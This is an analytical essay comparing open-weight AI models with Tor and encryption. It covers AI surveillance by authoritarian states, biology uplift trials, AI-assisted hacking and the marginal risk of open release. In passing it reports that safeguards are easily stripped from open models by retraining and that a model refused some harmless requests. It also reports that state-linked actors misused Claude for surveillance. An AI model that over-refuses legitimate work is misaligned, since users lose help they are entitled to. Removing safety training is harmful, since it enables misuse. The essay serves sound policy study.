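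But a model that reads messages can't yet replace an army. According to Tech Policy Press, Moscow police have used Sfera, the metro's facial-recognition payment system, to identify people who took part in earlier protests. An officer still has to stop them at the barrier. AI systems also need engineers, and officials to decide what counts as suspicious. A government that replaces 10,000 censors with 100 engineers depends on fewer people, but each of them can do more damage by leaving or leaking information.

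### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI reduces protest concerns facial recognition, an older technology than language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened when Chinese security agencies bought it. The paper matches 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020 with government contracts in the same prefectures, the level of administration below a province. One police contract from Heilongjiang in 2018 required a system covering at least 30 million people.

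When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies signed about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so they were mostly reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because the most restless places bought the most. The economists got around this with the weather, which affects whether people protest on a particular day. Software searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest, allowing for whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then tested whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form:

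unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + fixed differences between places and between quarters

With all variables measured in standard deviations, β₂ is about 0.92 and β₃ is about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest therefore goes with an increase in unrest of about 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same change in weather goes with an increase of about 0.69, which is a quarter smaller.

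Where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the software, Beraja and colleagues report that the effect of the weather fell by half, though their coefficients imply a fall of about 60 percent. Cameras alone made no difference. This suggests that the government gained from being able to identify people, which it couldn't do with just the cameras.

The study is also relevant to the argument about informers. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some of the people the state would otherwise have needed.

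Although the weather was random, AI purchases were not, so police forces that bought a lot of AI may have differed in some other way that kept people quiet. The economists found that facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that well-run or modern cities were simply calmer. The main estimate is only moderately precise, and in some versions it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

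They also found that spending on the repression funded innovation. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including products for private customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

Foreign buyers follow a similar pattern. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

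No comparable study of newer AI seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and the more recent evidence is less alarming. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) calls the ability to suppress any protest the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes. China, which has as much of this technology as anyone, has not acquired that ability. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a rising number of protests even as digital control has deepened. People still protest over unpaid wages and seized land because surveillance makes organising riskier but does not remove the grievances.

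Both findings can be true, because facial recognition may prevent some protests while a weaker economy causes more. We can't tell from a rising total how many protests there would have been without the cameras. Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the biggest difference in countries that never had China's neighbourhood committees and informers but can buy ready-made surveillance systems, as Geedge's customers bought their firewall.

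### What open release adds

None of this shows that publishing model weights makes matters worse. Governments can build or buy AI, and the Chinese police in the study did not need an openly released language model. Russia is putting $29 million into AI-powered censorship, according to the Human Rights Foundation. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Iran would not get such a deal from an American company, but it might get one from a Chinese company.

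Governments and their contractors also use closed models. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. State-linked organisations, contractors and commercial spyware companies had used Claude to build and run these operations, and some targets were dissidents living abroad. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points to a similar case that OpenAI reported.

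These cases give critics of open release their best argument. Anthropic could disrupt the operations because they ran through its service. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own machines, they would have had the same privacy that local use gives dissidents, and no company could have noticed. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, want AI companies to do more to curb such misuse, including notifying people, refusing harmful requests and preserving evidence. A developer can do none of these for a downloaded copy of its model, because it can't see how the copy is used.

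In the message-reading example, a ministry that used a closed American model would have to send 10 million of its citizens' messages a day to a foreign company, which could study them, report them or cut the ministry off. With an open-weight model, it could process the messages on its own servers. China doesn't need that help, and Russia probably needs little of it. The government that gains most is one that can run a few servers but can't train a good model, and doesn't want to depend on a Chinese supplier. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how much surveillance open models have made possible.

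Supporters can reply that any damage has mostly been done. Open models already in circulation can sort messages into harmless and suspicious, so withholding the next release would deny this ministry very little. The dissident has more to gain from that release, because the small models that fit on her laptop are still too weak for much of what she wants to do.

That reply is convincing when the task is reading messages, but weaker for harder tasks. The police would need a much better model to keep a fake member active in a Signal group for months without arousing suspicion than to sort posts, and the next release might be good enough.

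## How does misuse of Tor and encryption compare with misuse of open models?

On an average day in 2019, about one Tor user in fifteen connected to the hidden part of the network, where drug markets and child abuse sites operate. The others used Tor to reach ordinary websites. A similar figure can't be produced for open models, because nobody can see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The evidence on misuse of open models comes mostly from experiments, and so far it gives more reason to worry about hacking than about biological misuse.

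### Who uses Tor, and for what

In *Tor, what is it good for?* (2016), the political scientist Eric Jardine tested campaigners' long-standing claim that repression drives people to Tor. He compared 157 countries between 2011 and 2013, using political repression scores from Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedom. The scores run from 2 in the freest countries to 14 in the most repressive. Tor use was highest at the two ends of the scale and lowest in the middle. Jardine suggests that this is because people in free countries can use Tor at almost no risk, while people under repressive governments need it most.

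People at the two ends connect differently. For bridges, Tor's unlisted relays, Jardine's simplest equation is

effect of repression on bridge use = 5.26R² − 75.03R

where R is the repression score and the result is in uses per year for every 100,000 internet users. Only the differences between results matter. The equation gives −129 for the freest countries, −267 for a country with a score of 7 and −19 for the most repressive, so people use bridges most where repression is worst. For ordinary relays, which far more people use, the freest countries come out well ahead. Repression explains only about 5 percent of the variation in bridge use, and the study didn't measure what anyone used Tor for.

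*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (2020), which Jardine wrote with Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson, came closer to measuring that. The researchers estimated the share of Tor users in each country who connected to onion services, which are sites that exist only inside Tor and hide their own location as well as their visitors'. To do this, they collected data from about 1 percent of Tor's entry relays during much of 2019. An entry relay can't see a user's destination, but a connection to an onion service produces a distinctive pattern of traffic that the researchers could detect.

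The average was 6.7 percent overall, 7.8 percent in countries that Freedom House calls free, 6.7 percent in partly free countries and 4.8 percent in countries that are not free. These averages weight every country equally, and Lindner notes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that some small free countries have unusually high shares. But the pattern also appears among the countries with the most Tor users, where the share was somewhat higher in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands than in Iran, Russia and China.

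The Tor Project objected that the study treated every onion service as illicit and everything else as legitimate. Collier notes in *The Secret History of Tor* that the BBC and Facebook both run onion versions of their sites for people in authoritarian countries. The study's method can also miss harmful use. The Harvard student who emailed a bomb threat through Tor was using the ordinary web, so the method would have counted the threat as legitimate use.

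The objection is right about the range of sites but less convincing about which ones people visit. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports that a 2013 survey found child abuse material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, and that such sites were the most popular in measurements of visits. Jardine cites an estimate that they receive over 80 percent of visits. Their share of people is probably lower, because police and automated programs also visit these sites. Lindner is still justified in writing that most onion traffic goes to harmful content.

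### Who benefits and who is harmed

If these estimates are roughly right, Tor's criminal users are disproportionately in free, mostly rich countries, while more of its benefits go to people under repressive governments. Free countries are also better able to deal with the harm, because their police answer to courts and have some money to investigate. A government that funds Tor can reasonably accept this tradeoff on behalf of its citizens. But the study located only Tor's users, and their victims may live elsewhere. Someone in Finland, for example, may watch the abuse of a child in another country.

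The difference between countries is also modest. Even in free countries, fewer than one in ten users were visiting onion services. The researchers who surveyed onion services in 2013 wanted an end to support for developing them. Tor could in principle have dropped onion services and still let Iranians read foreign newspapers, although they would have lost the BBC's onion site.

### The police case against encryption

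The dispute over end-to-end encryption concerns many more people than the one over Tor. In April 2024, a few months after Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, European police chiefs issued a joint declaration against its spread. They complained that a company using it can't hand over readable messages even under a court order, and can no longer look for crimes on its own service.

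The loss of detection is probably more serious, because police need some reason to suspect a person before they can ask a court for anything. The American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation received about 36 million reports in 2023, mostly from Meta's services. Companies find much of the material they report by scanning what users send, which they can't do on their servers if encryption stops them from reading it.

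Security engineers reply that nobody knows how to give the police access to encrypted messages without making it possible for others to get in too. Fifteen of them, including Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, made this case in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Adding access makes a system more complicated, which creates more mistakes for attackers to find. It also creates a store of keys worth stealing. And a company that decrypts messages for the US government will find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

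Experience supports the engineers. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

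The police have other methods. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and by mid-2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a child abuse site on Tor, ran it for two weeks and identified many of its visitors by exploiting a flaw in their browsers. Such operations are slow and work only against groups that investigators have already found, so they don't replace the automatic detection that Meta gave up.

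The engineers have shown that weakening encryption for criminals weakens it for everyone else, but not that encryption does little harm. Their case is easier to accept because encryption hides only part of most crimes. A drug dealer still has to mail the drugs and collect the money, and the police can catch the dealer doing either.

### What changes when the tool can help

The engineers' argument applies when a government wants to read what people type into an AI model, but not when a model refuses to help with a weapon, because the refusal doesn't make anyone else's messages less secure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model. Open-weight models best protect a dissident's plans, but they also give criminals a model that no longer refuses to help them.

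Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, an American open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. An open model's refusals give little assurance against misuse, however, because these figures apply only to the model as published, not to retrained copies. Honest users who leave the model unchanged still have to put up with its mistaken refusals.

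Encryption hides what people say to each other, but they must already know how to do what they are planning. A capable model might supply some of the knowledge they lack or do some of the work. This is a difference of degree, since Tor's drug markets also made crimes easier to commit and libraries have always supplied knowledge. Researchers would need to measure how much a model adds to what people could already do.

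### How marginal risk works

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk, the added harm from an open release. One of their examples is fake sexual images of real people:

1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups make such images of public figures or people they know.
2. Establish the risk without open models. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 images of women.
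3. Examine existing defences. Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. Open image models made it much easier for unskilled people to target a particular person, and there were real victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself. It can't stop the general models from spreading, but it can act against models that someone has adapted for abuse.
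6. State the uncertainties. Better safeguards on future models won't prevent the misuse of those already in circulation.

They concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They thought the added risk was low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They also checked seven earlier studies of different dangers and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies couldn't show that open models had made matters worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

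Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. It can also miss a cumulative rise in risk when developers apply it to one release after another. In November 2026 Reflection AI reported a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Beam gave them no material advantage over Kimi K3, though the trial involved no laboratory work. The comparison was sensible, but every developer can compare its model with the previous release. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release looks important. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases add up.

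### What experiments in biology have found

The results of the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory are fairly reassuring, but have a wide margin of error. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and limited the other 76 to the rest of the internet. For eight weeks the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

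Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), and its members generally got further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the rates they got, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and the trial makes a very large one unlikely for models of that generation.

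The participants used closed models with the safety filters turned off, but the result probably also applies to open models of the same period. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

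Models have improved a lot since then, and AI seems to help more with computer work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. Laboratory skill is still an obstacle, but a trial from the summer of 2025 can't show how much it hinders someone using the models of late 2026.

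### Hacking

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a better model is more likely to increase what its user can do. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants until 2025, for example to translate or to write more convincing scam emails. Then the models got better at the attacks themselves. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it within eighteen months. The centre added that their attacks were still fairly easy to detect.

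*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) advises some caution about the British AI Security Institute's July estimate that open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. The tests of longer attacks covered only a handful of simulated networks, and the apparent savings from using open models are calculated from advertised prices, which leave out the cost of the attackers' own labour.

The same paper discusses whom a developer delays by withholding a model. A foreign intelligence service may soon find a substitute, while a small-time criminal may not bother to look for one. A hospital's security team may also have to wait for equally good help, or may never get it. Withholding a model reduces harm only if it holds back attackers more than defenders. The institute's figures can't show whether it does, because the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long either side would take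 to find a substitute.

This weakens Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion. They found no evidence that criminals were successfully using open models to find software flaws, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that autonomous agents so far seem mainly to help attackers. But it also expects them to bring security testing to organisations that can't afford it now, and points out that publishing a model prevents its gatekeeper from abusing control over it.

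### Two reasonable conclusions

Defenders of Tor can defend today's open language models on much the same grounds. People under repression gain a private tool that few alternatives can match. The only large laboratory trial suggests that AI gave novices modest help, and most of what an existing open model could add to the danger is already available from others. Even Özcan and colleagues, who want tighter rules for the most advanced open models, grant that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them. Free countries have tolerated Tor for two decades despite serious, well-documented crimes, so it would be inconsistent to demand that open models do no harm at all.

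The case for a different rule for open models depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Tor's harms are terrible for the victims, but they happen one crime at a time, which lets the police and Tor's developers respond. An open model that helped someone start an epidemic could do most of its damage in a single event, and its developer could not withdraw it afterwards. The epidemic would also spread to free and repressive countries alike, whereas some of Tor's harm falls mainly on free countries.

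The expected harm from releasing a model depends heavily on small probabilities. A 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 deaths on average, while a one in a million chance amounts to one. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, and a trial with 77 people in its AI group is too small to show whether one user in 10,000 would succeed. Özcan and colleagues are therefore right that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger either. Waiting for better data also harms people who lose a private tool in the meantime.

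*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) tries to put the stricter rule into practice. It would set a tighter limit on dangerous abilities for developers that plan to publish a model's weights, and would test the model after deliberately retraining it for harm. The developer would release the model in stages if the result fell between safe and unacceptable. The framework cites GLM-5.3, which security partners examined before the developer, Z.AI, offered wider access and finally published the weights. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is partly a company's favourable account of its own conduct, but it shows that a developer can delay publication without giving it up.

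The two conclusions mostly concern different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Most models that run on a dissident's laptop probably fit that description. A rule for the few most capable models would restrict her little at first, but more as computing gets cheaper and laptops can run models as strong as those the rule now covers.

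Developers can reduce this conflict by removing dangerous material from the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, and Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added later. Filtering resembles the proposal to keep Tor but drop the onion services. A model that never learned how to make pathogens can still translate a leaflet, though Tse and colleagues warn that it could use dangerous information a user supplies. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because removing a model's ability to find flaws in code would also prevent it from helping activists fix them.
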